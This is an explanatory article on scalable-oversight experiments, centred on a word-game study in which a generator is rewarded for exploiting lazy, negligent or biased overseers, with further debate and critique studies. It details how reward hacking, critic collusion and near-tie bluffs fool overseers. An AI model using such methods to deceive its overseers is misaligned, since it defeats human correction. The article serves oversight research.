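Each overseer is a Python function that repeatedly checks which of two words is more similar to the clue. The *robust* overseer makes no mistakes. The *lazy* overseer skips two of the six good words, and the *negligent* overseer skips two of the four bad ones. Tzfati and Juan V compare these flaws to those of people judging a draft law, who may not think through all its benefits or may miss a legally significant detail. The *biased* overseer misjudges how similar words are to the clue.

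The researchers tested three protocols, or ways of assisting the overseer during training. The simplest is direct scoring, in which the overseer finds the bad word most similar to the clue and counts the good words that are even more similar. A lazy overseer that skipped "wave" and "fish" would give "ocean" a score of 1. A negligent overseer that skipped "beach" and "piano" would treat "desert" as the most similar bad word and give the clue a 5.

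In *consultancy*, the generator also lists the words its clue is meant to suggest, called targets. The overseer accepts the list if it finds every target more similar to the clue than every bad word. It no longer has to search the good words, so a lazy overseer does no harm. A negligent overseer can still make mistakes, for example by accepting a list that includes salt because it never looked at beach.

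In the *critiques* protocol, a critic trained alongside the generator makes three objections to the list. Each claims that the guesser will pick a certain bad word before a certain target, such as beach before salt. The overseer rejects the list if any objection is right. It does not have to search the good or bad words, so neither laziness nor negligence affects its verdict.

| Protocol | Words the overseer searches | Lazy overseer | Negligent overseer |
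| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct scoring | Good and bad | Underrates some clues | Overrates some clues |
| Consultancy | Bad | No effect | Accepts some wrong lists |
| Critiques | Neither | No effect | No effect |

Where the table lists "no effect", the flawed part of the code never runs. With critiques, training with a lazy overseer is therefore identical to training with a robust one if both runs use the same random numbers. Tzfati and Juan V confirmed this by starting the duplicate runs and stopping them once the first few steps matched exactly.

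The design of the protocol therefore protects against these two flaws without the models having to learn how. Human flaws are harder to keep out of the judgment of objections. Someone who skims a draft law and misses a clause may also skim the objection that points it out.

### Turning a verdict into a reward

Direct scoring produces a number that can serve as the reward, but the other protocols produce only a verdict. Tzfati and Juan V first tried giving one point per target for an accepted list and nothing for a rejected one, and the generator learned to name a single target.

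Suppose n of the generator's targets are certain to be right and it can add another. It gains one point if the new target is right and loses n points if it is wrong, so adding the target raises its expected score only if the chance of being right is above n/(n + 1). This threshold is 50% for a second target, 67% for a third and 83% for a sixth. The shape of the reward can therefore cause the timidity described at the start, even if every verdict is correct.

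The researchers solved this by making the reward grow exponentially with the number of targets, so that each additional target is worth naming at about the same level of confidence. They set that level to the average number of targets in the current batch of training examples, divided by six. If a batch averages three targets, the level is 50%. Apart from a term that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, the reward at that level is 2ⁿ − 1 for an accepted list of n targets, −1 for a rejected list and 0 for an empty one. An accepted list of three targets earns 7, and one of six earns 63.

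### Rewarding the generator for deception

When oversight works in a single experiment, the generator may simply have failed to find the overseer's weakness. Tzfati and Juan V therefore gave the generator an *adversarial incentive* to look for it. They compared the overseer with a reference overseer that has no flaws. If R_o is the reward the overseer would give and R_r the reward the reference overseer would give, the generator earns

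R = R_o + α(R_o − R_r)

where α sets the strength of the incentive. With α at 0.75, an output that both overseers value at 4 earns 4. One that the overseer values at 4 and the reference overseer at 0 earns 7. The incentive changes nothing when the two agree. An earlier version without this property had made training worse even with a robust overseer.

In the word game, unlike in Kenton and colleagues' test with deceptive prompts, the generator's reward itself favours deception. Under direct scoring, this produced the following results on 4,096 random boards:

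| Overseer | α | True score | Overseer's score | Overseer's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | 0 or 0.75 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% |
| Lazy | 0 | 3.06 | 2.40 | 49% |
| Lazy | 0.75 | 2.71 | 2.30 | 66% |
| Negligent | 0 | 2.78 | 4.22 | 43% |
| Negligent | 0.75 | 1.73 | 4.00 | 25% |

With the negligent overseer, the incentive lowered the true score by more than a third but the overseer's score by only 5%, so a developer who saw only the overseer's scores would hardly notice the drop. Even without the incentive, the overseer's score kept rising during training after the true score had levelled off, much as the reward did in Google DeepMind's maths experiment without a critic.

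The lazy overseer became more accurate under the incentive because the generator's clues got worse. This overseer underrates clues, so R_o − R_r is often negative. For example, a clue that it scores at 2 and the reference overseer scores at 4 earns a reward of only 0.5. The generator therefore lost reward for every good word the overseer had skipped, and its true score fell towards the overseer's estimate.

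Consultancy made the negligent overseer harder to exploit but did not fully protect it. The incentive still lowered the true score from 2.70 to 2.35. Tzfati and Juan V also tried a weaker flaw, in which the overseer skipped only one bad word. With this flaw, an incentive half as strong lowered the true score by about 0.65 points under direct scoring, but they could not produce a visible effect under consultancy.

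A commenter on the post noted that the experiment tests whether a generator can exploit the overseer's flaws to get more reward, not whether the overseer can detect *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). To study sandbagging, the commenter suggested rewarding the generator for the lowest possible reference score and penalizing it if the overseer's score fell below a set floor. The commenter expected such a generator to exploit the lazy overseer. Tzfati replied that detecting sandbagging seemed to require an example of the same model doing better.

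### Results with a critic

The next table covers only overseers that have no flaws or whose flaws have no effect under the protocol. For critiques, the reference overseer ignores the objections and checks every target against every bad word, so it also detects when the critic has missed something.

| Protocol | α | True score | Overseer's score | Reference score | Overseer's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
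| Direct scoring | 0 or 0.75 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% |
| Consultancy | 0 or 0.75 | 3.11 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 100% |
| Critiques | 0 | 2.95 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 91% |
| Critiques | 0.75 | 2.87 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 91% |

With critiques, the incentive lowered the true score by only 0.08 and left the overseer's accuracy at 91%. Each row describes one training run, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

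The true score of 2.95 and the overseer's score of 0.78 are on different scales, so the gap between them does not mean that the overseer underrated the clues. The true score depends only on the clue. For consultancy and critiques, the overseer's score is the number of targets on an accepted list, or 0 if the overseer rejects the list. If the generator gave the clue "ocean" and named wave, ship, fish and salt, the true score would be 3. But the list is wrong because beach comes before salt, so a correct overseer would reject it and record a 0.

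The overseer's score and the reference score use the same scale, so they can be compared. Tzfati and Juan V report that the generator learned to name either no targets or all six. If it always did so, an overseer's score of 0.78 means that the overseer accepted a list of six on 13% of boards, and a reference score of 0.24 means that only 4% of boards had a correct list of six. The difference of 9 percentage points accounts for all of the overseer's errors, which occurred when it accepted a wrong list because none of the critic's three objections was valid.

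About two thirds of the lists the overseer accepted were therefore wrong. The 91% accuracy looks much better because it also includes the wrong lists the overseer rejected and the empty lists, which the overseer could hardly misjudge.

#### Why the generator named all six words

Tzfati and Juan V suggest that a longer list makes the critic less likely to find a valid objection by chance. When the generator could not find a clue for all six words, it earned more by admitting this and naming none.

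The explanation about chance works if the additional targets are right, since they give the critic more ways to go wrong, but on the "ocean" board they are wrong. With wave, ship, fish and salt as targets, 1 of the 16 possible objections is valid, and three different objections chosen at random would include it 19% of the time. With all six words as targets, 4 of 24 are valid, and three chosen the same way would include at least one valid objection 44% of the time.

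The exponential reward is probably a larger part of the explanation. With the reward for batches that average three targets, the correct list of three earns 7. Against a critic that objects at random, the list of four earns about 12 on average and the list of six about 35. The correct list becomes the better choice only if the critic defeats the list of six more than 87.5% of the time. The reward that corrected the generator's timidity may therefore have encouraged it to overclaim.

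The strategy also affected the clues. The generator's clues made sense to people under consultancy, perhaps because the generator had to argue for them by naming targets. Under direct scoring and critiques, the clues suited the guesser but often seemed alien to people.

#### The cost of oversight

Direct scoring averaged 8.96 comparisons per clue. Finding the most similar of four bad words takes three comparisons, and checking six good words against it takes six more. Consultancy averaged 4.52 and critiques 2.25, presumably because the overseer could stop once it upheld one of the three objections.

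Tzfati and Juan V trained with direct scoring for 336 steps and with the other protocols for 672. Direct scoring and consultancy therefore required about the same total overseer work, and critiques required about half as much. But because the critic also had to be trained, each step with critiques took about twice as much computation as a step with consultancy. The generator also learned most slowly with critiques, reaching a true score of 2.7 after roughly 300 steps, compared with 200 for consultancy and 50 for direct scoring.

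On larger boards, critiques would save more of the overseer's time. With 60 good words and 40 bad ones, direct scoring would take 99 comparisons, while checking three objections would still take at most three. Much of the work would pass to the critic, which would have up to 2,400 objections to choose from.

### Why an objection could never be too good

The commenter also suggested why the incentive had only a small effect under critiques. In the word game, the most damaging objection always cites the bad word that determines the true score. The commenter concluded that a critique can never be "too good", meaning convincing enough to defeat a correct list.

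On the "ocean" board, for example, if the generator names wave, ship and fish, the critic can make 12 different objections, one for each pairing of a bad word with a target. Its best attempt is that beach comes before fish, which the overseer dismisses because beach scores 0.53 and fish scores 0.58. The other 11 objections are further from the truth. If the generator adds salt, which scores 0.49, the critic can truthfully object that beach comes before salt.

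In general, a list is correct when

min over targets t of s(t) > max over bad words b of s(b)

The critic's best objection compares the least similar target with the most similar bad word, the two words in this formula. If that objection fails, every other objection fails too and the list is correct. A critic that searches harder for a damaging objection can therefore only make the verdict more accurate.

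In the earlier calculation of penalties, the critic gained by choosing the most convincing of several false objections. In this game, the overseer believes no false objection, so having more of them to choose from does not help the critic. Any penalty above zero would therefore deter false objections without discouraging valid ones.

#### What the argument leaves unexplained

The commenter explains why the critic could not make the overseer reject a correct list. But the adversarial incentive rewards the generator when the overseer accepts too much, which happens when the critic misses a flaw. The incentive's small effect therefore also depended on how many flaws the critic found, and on the generator not learning to exploit the flaws the critic missed.

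A further test supports this. Tzfati and Juan V replaced the language models with a search that sampled clues at random, worked out the best targets and critiques for each, and kept the clue with the highest reward. When the search chose among eight clues, the true score was 3.07 and the overseer was right every time, with or without the incentive. The language model critic did worse because it sometimes missed a valid objection.

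Only the generator received the adversarial incentive. A critic with a similar incentive still could not get a correct list rejected, but it could help a wrong list through by making three false objections, which the overseer would dismiss before accepting the list. The rules of the game do not prevent a critic from deliberately sparing bad work in this way, which is the collusion that Brown-Cohen and Kenton worried about.

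The post does not give the formula for the critic's reward, and a search did not find the project's code, which might contain it. In this game, rewarding upheld objections would have the same effect as rewarding valid ones, because the overseer upholds only valid objections. The experiment therefore cannot show which of the rewards discussed earlier best prevents false objections.

The models were also small and old by current standards. Tzfati and Juan V adapted the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, and they thought that even their longest runs had not fully converged. A stronger generator might learn to predict which wrong targets the critic would miss, but a stronger critic would miss fewer of them.

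### The two conditions

Protection against false objections depends on two conditions, one of which is that every word the critic may cite is bad and the overseer knows it. Suppose the critic could cite any word on the board and objected that "ship" comes before "fish". That is true, since 0.64 is greater than 0.58, but irrelevant, because "ship" is a good word and the guesser will carry on. An overseer that checked only the similarities would reject a correct list. The experiment rules this out by allowing the critic to cite only bad words. The commenter proposed relaxing the rule by mixing in neutral words, which the overseer might mistake for bad ones.

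The other condition is that the overseer compares similarities correctly. If it put the similarity of beach at 0.60 instead of 0.53, it would believe the objection that beach comes before fish and reject a correct list. An error of 0.04 would not change the verdict, because the similarity of fish is 0.05 higher than that of beach. But the critic chooses which words to compare, so it can look for a pair close enough that a small error changes the verdict. The experiment's biased overseer errs in the other direction by underrating some of the bad words.

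Similar conditions apply to the averaging function from the beginning. Suppose the critic can object only by giving an input for which the function returns the wrong result, and the overseer checks by running it. The critic could point out that the function crashes on a list containing the word "three". This is true but irrelevant because the function only has to handle lists of numbers, so the overseer has to know which inputs count. The critic could also give the list [0.1, 0.2], for which Python returns 0.15000000000000002 because of the way computers store decimals. To dismiss this objection, the overseer has to recognize that the result is close enough to 0.15.

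## Using distractors to test the overseer

The commenter proposed mixing harmless "neutral" words with the bad ones on the CodeNames board, which would make the overseer decide whether an objection matters. The overseer could reveal the type of only a few words, so a critic might manipulate it into being too pessimistic. The commenter suggested this for future work and did not run it.

A neutral word would serve as a *distractor*, an item that resembles the relevant one closely enough that telling them apart takes real checking.

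### Neutral words

The comment does not specify the exact rules. Suppose the guesser can pick neutral words without ending its turn, and the "ocean" board also contains the neutral words river (0.66), storm (0.62) and island (0.60). As before, the list of wave, ship and fish is correct, and adding salt would make it wrong.

| Objection | Is the comparison true? | Is the cited word bad? | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
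| Beach comes before salt | Yes | Yes | Valid |
| Beach comes before fish | No | Yes | False |
| River comes before fish | Yes | No | Irrelevant |

The critic attacks the correct list by citing river, storm and island, all of which are closer to the clue than fish (0.58). The overseer may reveal one word. If it treats unrevealed words as bad, it reveals river, finds that the word is neutral, and still rejects the list because of storm and island.

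An overseer that treats unrevealed words as harmless accepts the correct list but has trouble with the wrong one. Suppose the critic cites beach, river and storm against the list that includes salt. If the overseer reveals one of these words at random, it finds the bad one only a third of the time.

If every list faces one of these two attacks, an overseer that treats unrevealed words as bad rejects everything. J, the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong work, is then 0, and the generator learns nothing. An overseer that treats unrevealed words as harmless accepts every correct list and two thirds of the wrong ones, so J is 1/3. If the overseer instead accepts with probability a whenever the revealed word is neutral, it accepts a fraction a of the correct lists and 2a/3 of the wrong ones, so J is a/3, which is highest when a is 1. For training, this overseer therefore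 does best to ignore any claim it has not checked, even though most wrong lists then earn a reward.

#### Changing the critic's rules

If the critic may raise only one objection, the overseer can reveal the cited word and judge the objection correctly every time. But the critic must then identify beach as the bad word. If it cannot distinguish bad words from neutral ones, it would cite beach only a third of the time, and the overseer would miss as many wrong lists as before.

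The developer could also subtract λ from the critic's reward for each neutral word the overseer reveals. If the overseer treats unrevealed words as harmless, citing three neutral words earns −λ, so any penalty deters this attack. If the overseer treats unrevealed words as bad, the same attack earns 1 − λ, so the penalty must exceed the full reward for a rejection to deter it.

As with the penalties discussed earlier, the charge can be too high. Suppose the rules force the critic to cite three different words and only "beach" is bad. With an overseer that treats unrevealed words as harmless, the critic earns (1 − 2λ)/3 on average, so a charge λ above 0.5 would discourage it from reporting a real flaw. The rules should therefore let the critic cite only "beach".

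### Hit rates and false alarms

Testing whether the overseer can tell valid objections from false or irrelevant ones requires two numbers. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of valid objections that the overseer upholds. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of false or irrelevant objections that it upholds. H and F estimate t and f, respectively, in the penalty calculation.

Psychologists studying perception and memory use *signal detection theory* to separate two reasons why these rates might change. In this theory, each objection convinces the overseer to some degree, and the overseer upholds it if the degree of conviction passes a threshold. If conviction follows a normal distribution with the same spread for valid and invalid objections, then

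d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The *sensitivity*, d′, measures how much more convincing the overseer finds valid objections than invalid ones. The *criterion*, c, measures how much it takes to persuade the overseer. A low c means that it readily upholds objections and rejects outputs.

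Suppose an overseer upholds 80 of 100 valid objections and 30 of 100 invalid ones. Then z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −0.52, which gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of −0.16. The developer then tells the overseer to be more sceptical of the critic, and it upholds 60 valid objections and 13 invalid ones. The false-alarm rate has fallen by more than half, but d′ is still about 1.4, so the overseer is no better at telling valid objections from invalid ones. Its c has risen to 0.44, which means it is more reluctant to uphold objections of either kind.

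The test should also measure false-alarm rates separately for false and irrelevant objections. In the game with neutral words, an overseer that compares similarities perfectly would dismiss every false objection, but it could still uphold nearly every irrelevant one if it treated unrevealed words as bad.

### Near misses

An obvious distractor reveals little about an overseer. Suppose that when the overseer compares two words, its estimate of the difference in similarity has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The table shows how often it would believe that each bad word on the "ocean" board comes before fish:

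| Cited word | How much closer fish is to the clue | Chance of upholding the false objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beach | 0.05 | 31% |
| Desert | 0.23 | 1% |
| Train | 0.38 | Less than 0.01% |
| Piano | 0.46 | Less than 0.01% |

A test that used only train and piano could not distinguish this overseer from a perfect one. Choosing among the four words at random would give a false-alarm rate of about 8%. But a critic trained to win would learn to cite beach, which raises the rate to 31%. If it could also predict the overseer's errors on particular words, the rate would be even higher. Rates measured on random objections therefore understate how often an optimised critic will succeed, which is another reason to measure them on the current critic's objections.

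Obvious distractors are still useful for detecting inattention. If an overseer rates "piano" as closer than "fish" to "ocean", it is probably not comparing the words.

A distractor can also turn out to be a correct answer. *QASC* (2019), a dataset of multiple-choice questions, takes its wrong options from the correct answers to other questions, so that a model cannot spot the right answer from the options alone. It uses a language model to remove options that are too easy to rule out. It also chooses options from very different questions to make accidental right answers less likely, and removes any option that at least one annotator considered valid. False objections written to test an overseer need a similar check, because an overseer that upholds an accidentally valid objection has not made a mistake.

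### The strongest wrong answers in QuALITY

People can help select near misses. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 four-option questions about stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens. Annotators read the whole text, answered the questions and marked the best distractor among the remaining options. Other annotators had only 40 seconds with the text and five more seconds to answer. Pang and colleagues labelled a question hard if most of these hurried readers got it wrong, as they did for half the questions.

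Choosing the option that shared the most words with the text gave the right answer only 26.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so word matching does not reliably separate the right answer from the distractors. But annotators often disagreed about which distractor was best, with an agreement score of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different distractors may tempt different readers, so a developer should choose them by trying them on overseers similar to the one under test.

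In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used these distractors to test whether arguments help people find the truth. They kept a wrong option if at least three of five hurried readers chose it or more than half of the careful readers marked it as the best distractor. Writers then argued for either the right answer or this distractor. The writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their side, so their incentive was much like that of a critic rewarded for persuasion.

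The judges had 90 seconds with the text. Quotations selected by the writers made the judges more accurate, but adding the writers' arguments did not improve accuracy further. Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments may not have helped because each writer worked independently, so nobody pointed out the weaknesses in the other side's case.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results on hard questions from the same dataset. Two models argued over three rounds, one for the right answer and one for the best distractor. The judges could not read the text, but a tool marked which of the models' quotations came from it.

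| Help given to the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two models debating | 88% | 76% |

Without help, model judges did no better than chance, so the distractors were about as plausible to them as the right answers. Debate may have helped partly by giving judges evidence they could not otherwise see. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage in such experiments shrinks when the judge can read the passage.

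Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising models' arguments, by sampling several and keeping the one that a preference model rated most persuasive. When a model argued alone, this helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and judges became less accurate. In debates between two models, it helped the side with the right answer more, and judges became more accurate. A critic whose objections nobody answers is closer to the model arguing alone, although the overseer can at least compare its objection with the output.

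Each of these debates has one right answer and one wrong one, so a judge cannot mistakenly reject both. The debates therefore test an overseer's sensitivity better than its readiness to reject good work.

### Finding the actual error

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how well a judge recognises a flawed answer and how well it finds the actual error. Its five datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics, programming and the artificial language Lojban, and include long solutions in which experts have identified the errors. A model classifies each solution as correct or flawed and describes any error it finds. Another model then checks whether this is the error the expert found.

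| Dataset | Correct and flawed items | F1 from calling everything correct | Best model's F1 | Actual errors found by the best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | 191 and 191 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Mathematics questions | 95 and 95 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 87% |
| Medical questions | 62 and 160 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 80% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 316 and 613 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 77% |

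The F1 scores treat correct items as the class to detect. The third column, calculated from the number of items, shows why a score of 0.80 on the science questions is less impressive than it looks. Models that are similarly good at classifying solutions can also differ in how well they find errors. GPT-4o classified science solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at finding the errors.

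In the last row, which is the most relevant to critics, the model reads a program and an argument about whether the program is correct, then judges the argument. Recchia and colleagues also made a harder subset of arguments that reach the right verdict through subtly faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in only 40% of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26%.

The experts disagreed often enough that some of these cases may be ambiguous, and newer models may do better than the 2024 and 2025 models in the study. Still, an overseer with these abilities would accept many false objections to flawed outputs, so it would be a poor meta-verifier even if its verdicts on the programs were nearly always right.

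### Planted errors and clean controls

A test of the overseer needs both outputs with planted errors, like the bugs that OpenAI's programmers inserted to train CriticGPT, and clean outputs on which the same objections would be false. An overseer that upholds every objection would pass a test that used only planted errors.

The averaging function from the beginning can serve as such a pair:

| Objection | Function that crashes on an empty list | Repaired function |
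| --- | --- | --- |
| It crashes on an empty list | Valid | False |
| It discards the remainder when dividing | False | False |
| It has no comments | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The first objection has the same wording in both cases, so its length, tone and apparent expertise don't indicate whether it is valid. An overseer that upholds it for both functions is responding to the objection without checking the code. If each overseer sees only one function from each pair, it cannot find the planted error by comparing the two.

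Recchia and colleagues warn that planted errors may differ from those a deceptive model would produce, or from those that appear after training with debate. Planted errors should therefore supplement a sample of the generator's real mistakes.

The clean outputs also have to be correct, and the tests used to check them can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues ran into this problem with BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks. In their earlier experiments, debate seemed to raise the share of wrong programs the overseer accepted from 30%, when it saw only the program, to 90%. They traced much of this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, the models' programs returned ten dates and the overseer accepted them, but the official test passed only programs that returned nine.

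An automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. When a task is flawed, a program can follow the instructions and still fail the official test. A critic could then truthfully object that the program will fail, and an overseer who sensibly dismissed the objection would be marked wrong.

### Five critics and overseers

The later experiments by Elasky and colleagues come closest to testing discrimination on real outputs. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles with known correct results. The same model served as generator and critic. For each pairing, the table gives the gain in macro-F1 over a baseline in which the overseer gets input only from the generator.

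| Critic and overseer | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Overseer checked for itself, without a critic | Overseer checked for itself, with a critic | Correct answers the critic objected to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% | 34 of 719 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% | 1 of 75 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% | 2 of 72 |
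| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% | 29 of 665 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 106 of 644 |

The counts in the last column were calculated from published percentages, so the larger ones are approximate. The results for the last two pairs are compatible with no effect, although the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points.

#### When the overseer stops checking

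A model read samples of correct verdicts and labeled whether the overseer had done its own checking, such as by tracing the code on an input. No person verified these labels, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The two overseers that gained nothing checked even less when they saw only the critic's opening statement, with gpt-oss-20B checking just 16% of the time.

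One of the overseer's mistakes shows how a valid objection can fail. A program gave the right answer for every positive n but printed 4 instead of 1 for n = 0. The critic pointed out that the program failed at zero. The overseer then wrote a table of checks in which it invented a special rule for zero that made the program print 1, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence. Elasky and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts before using debate, to see whether the overseer checks the critic's claims or only summarises them. They also recommend comparing the critic's accuracy with that of the overseer working alone, since a critic that is no more accurate adds little.

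#### False objections to correct answers

The critics objected to 1% to 3% of correct puzzle answers and 4% to 16% of correct programs. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily an overseer can recognize a false objection. A rule invented for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples, but an incorrect trace of a program looks convincing to anyone who does not run the code.

In one such trace, the critic followed a correct program step by step but skipped a line that reduced a counter, so it concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the generator pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. On a puzzle, another critic worked out the right answer, then misread a 6 in the generator's identical answer as a 7. Mistakes like these would make good distractors because the overseer can expose them only by going back to the output.

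These critics had not been trained to win, so their counts are weak evidence of how often a critic rewarded for persuasion would object to correct answers. The totals also do not show how often each overseer upheld the false objections. Gemini 3 Flash must have dismissed the only one it received, because it accepted every correct answer in the debates.

#### Sensitivity and readiness to reject

The published error rates do allow a signal-detection analysis of the overseers' verdicts on whole answers. Here a hit means rejecting a wrong answer, and a false alarm means rejecting a correct one. The next table compares an overseer that sees only the answer with one that also sees the critic's opening statement:

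| Overseer | Critic's statement | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | No | 35% | 6% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Yes | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | No | 60% | 35% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | Yes | 51% | 1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The critic made both overseers more sensitive but moved their criteria in opposite directions. Qwen3.5-35B had been accepting too many wrong programs, and the critic gave it reasons to reject them. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting correct answers to puzzles it often could not solve itself, and the critic's agreement led it to accept more of them. It also became slightly more likely to accept wrong answers. The final d′ for Opus 4.5 is imprecise because it depends on a single false alarm.

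The critic could give this reassurance because it was free to agree. A critic rewarded only for rejections would have no reason to give it, and an overseer like Opus 4.5 might keep rejecting correct answers.

#### Overseers that invent their own flaws

An overseer can also make up an objection that no critic raised. In one debate, the generator and critic correctly agreed that a program worked. The overseer, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected the program, claiming that an index of −1 would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just above prevented this by checking that the index was not −1.

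The overseer's instructions may have encouraged such mistakes by telling it to distrust the generator's defence and to work through an example independently. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and related instructions, Qwen3.5-35B became more accurate without a critic, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. About half of the original gain therefore came from correcting an overseer that the original prompt had made less accurate. With the larger Qwen3.5-122B as overseer and the original instructions, the gain was only 3.3 points. But the simpler prompt made gpt-oss-20B less accurate, partly because the model more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

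## How a biased sense of similarity lets manipulation back in

In the CodeNames experiment, an overseer that compares words correctly never upholds a false objection. In *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, Tzfati and Juan V also test a *biased* overseer, which halves the similarity between the clue and two of the four bad words. They compare this overseer to a person who is attached to certain details of a draft law, or who gives too little weight to some of its consequences.

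Suppose this overseer halves the similarity scores of beach and piano on the "ocean" board. Beach drops from 0.53 to 0.265, so desert, at 0.35, appears to be the closest bad word. Five good words score above 0.35, so under direct scoring the clue gets a 5 instead of a 3, just as it did from the negligent overseer. Without a critic, bias and negligence had similar effects throughout the experiment.

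### Why a critic repairs neglect but not bias

Suppose the generator names wave, ship, fish and salt, and the critic correctly objects that beach comes before salt. The negligent overseer checks beach because the objection names it, and rejects the list. The biased overseer compares its scores for the two words, 0.265 and 0.49, and dismisses the objection. A critic can tell an overseer which words to compare, but the overseer still makes the comparison, which the bias distorts.

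Sometimes the critic can avoid the overseer's bias by raising a different objection. If the list also included glass, at 0.22, the critic could cite desert, which this overseer does not halve. The critic has no such objection to the list that ends with salt.

The table gives the results for the biased overseer. As before, the search chooses among eight clues, and α is the strength of the adversarial incentive.

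| Source of clues | Protocol | True score, α = 0 | Overseer's accuracy, α = 0 | True score, α = 0.75 | Overseer's accuracy, α = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | Direct scoring | 2.69 | 41% | 1.46 | 22% |
| Trained model | Consultancy | 2.76 | 71% | 2.38 | 65% |
| Trained model | Critiques | 2.60 | 72% | 2.40 | 65% |
| Search | Direct scoring | 2.24 | 34% | 1.16 | 13% |
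| Search | Consultancy | 2.20 | 33% | 1.13 | 12% |
| Search | Critiques | 2.25 | 35% | 1.16 | 13% |

With a critic, the bias lowered the trained model's true score from 2.95 to 2.60 and the overseer's accuracy from 91% to 72%. If the generator again named either no targets or all six, the overseer accepted a list on about 32% of boards, but only 4% of boards had a correct list. About seven in eight accepted lists were therefore wrong, compared with two thirds without the bias.

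In the search results, the critic offered almost no protection against bias. The incentive lowered the true score by about 1.1 points under every protocol, whereas the same search with a critic led to no mistakes when the overseer was negligent. For the trained model, the incentive lowered the true score by 1.23 under direct scoring but by only 0.20 with critiques. The drop with critiques was probably smaller than in the search because the trained generator had not learned to exploit the bias fully. Tzfati and Juan V suggest that the search may also have exploited noise in the embedding model.

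### When a bias changes the verdict

The biased overseer underrates bad words, so it dismisses valid objections, which helps the generator. An overseer that overrated bad words would help the critic by upholding false objections.

Let β be the factor by which the overseer multiplies the similarity of bad word b, and suppose the critic claims that b comes before target t. The claim is valid if s(b) > s(t), and the overseer upholds it if β s(b) > s(t). With similarities above zero, both conditions depend on the ratio

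r = s(t) / s(b)

The objection is valid when r is below 1, and the overseer upholds it when r is below β. The overseer therefore makes a mistake only when r lies between 1 and β:

- If β < r < 1, it dismisses a valid objection.
- If 1 < r < β, it upholds a false one.

For example, if the target's similarity to the clue is 0.42 and the bad word's is 0.30, r is 1.4. The objection is false, but an overseer with a factor above 1.4 upholds it. If the bad word's similarity is 0.60 instead, r is 0.7. The objection is valid, but an overseer with a factor below 0.7 dismisses it. The experiment used a factor of 0.5, so the overseer upholds an objection only if the bad word is more than twice as similar to the clue as the target is.

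The next table applies this to objections that cite beach on the "ocean" board.

| Beach comes before | r | Objection | Factor that reverses the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wave | 1.34 | False | Above 1.34 |
| Ship | 1.21 | False | Above 1.21 |
| Fish | 1.09 | False | Above 1.09 |
| Salt | 0.92 | Valid | Below 0.92 |
| Blue | 0.77 | Valid | Below 0.77 |
| Glass | 0.42 | Valid | Below 0.42 |

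As with random errors, near ties are the easiest to exploit, because r is close to 1 and a slight bias is enough to change the overseer's judgment. Overrating beach by 10% makes the overseer reject a correct list that includes fish, and underrating it by 10% makes it accept a wrong list that includes salt. Train has a similarity of only 0.20, and the overseer could nearly triple that without ranking train ahead of fish. So whether a bias affects words near the boundary matters more than how large it is.

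If the overseer overrates bad words, the generator's only protection is to avoid near ties. If the overseer overrated every bad word by a factor of 1.25, the critic could defeat any list that included ship or fish. The generator would have to name only wave, even though three targets are correct. This is another way false objections can lead a generator to leave out correct answers.

#### The direction left untested

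A commenter argued that a critique could never be "too good". Tzfati replied that it would be if the overseer overestimated how similar a bad word was to the clue, and that the biased overseer seemed to cover this case. But the reported runs used only a factor of 0.5, so they show what happens when an overseer dismisses valid objections but don't test the opposite case.

A critic would need little extra skill to exploit an overseer that overrated all bad words equally. It would find its best bluff the same way it finds its best valid objection, so learning to find real flaws would also teach it which bluffs to try.

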